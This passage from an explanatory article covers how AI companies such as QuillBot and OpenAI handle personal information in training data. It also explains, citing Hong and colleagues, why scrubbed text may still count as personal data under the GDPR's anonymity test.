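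The company behind the writing assistant QuillBot discloses less. QuillBot's *Does the training data include personal or sensitive information* says that a program replaces "certain sensitive fields" with pseudonyms before training, but does not name the fields. The company acknowledges that its public, user and synthetic text may contain personal information. Its staff remove any personal information they encounter in the data they label.

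Users often describe their own lives to chatbots. OpenAI trains on conversations from users whose settings allow it, after separating the conversations from the users' accounts and filtering out identifying information. This prevents a simple lookup by account, but what users write about themselves can still identify them, as Xin and colleagues showed in a linking test on real ChatGPT conversations.

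### When EU law treats text as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, but Hong and colleagues explain that data is anonymous only if nobody in it can be identified by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Removing a fixed list of identifiers, as HIPAA's Safe Harbor method largely does, is not enough if the remaining details still identify a person. Keller's note would probably fail this test even without her name, because her museum job could identify her.

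The standard also depends on what attackers can do. If an AI agent can identify someone from scrubbed text for a few dollars, then presumably somebody is reasonably likely to use that method. Text that counted as anonymous a few years ago might therefore no longer qualify.

The GDPR has no general exemption for information already on a public website, whereas California and Oregon exempt some publicly available information from their privacy laws. Hong and colleagues conclude that CommonPool still contains personal data despite the blurring, and that a company training a model on it has duties under the GDPR if the company is in the EU or offers the model to people there. The company would need a legal basis for using the data and would have to respond to deletion requests, although finding one person's data among billions of samples may be practically impossible. This is the researchers'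 interpretation of the law, not a court ruling.
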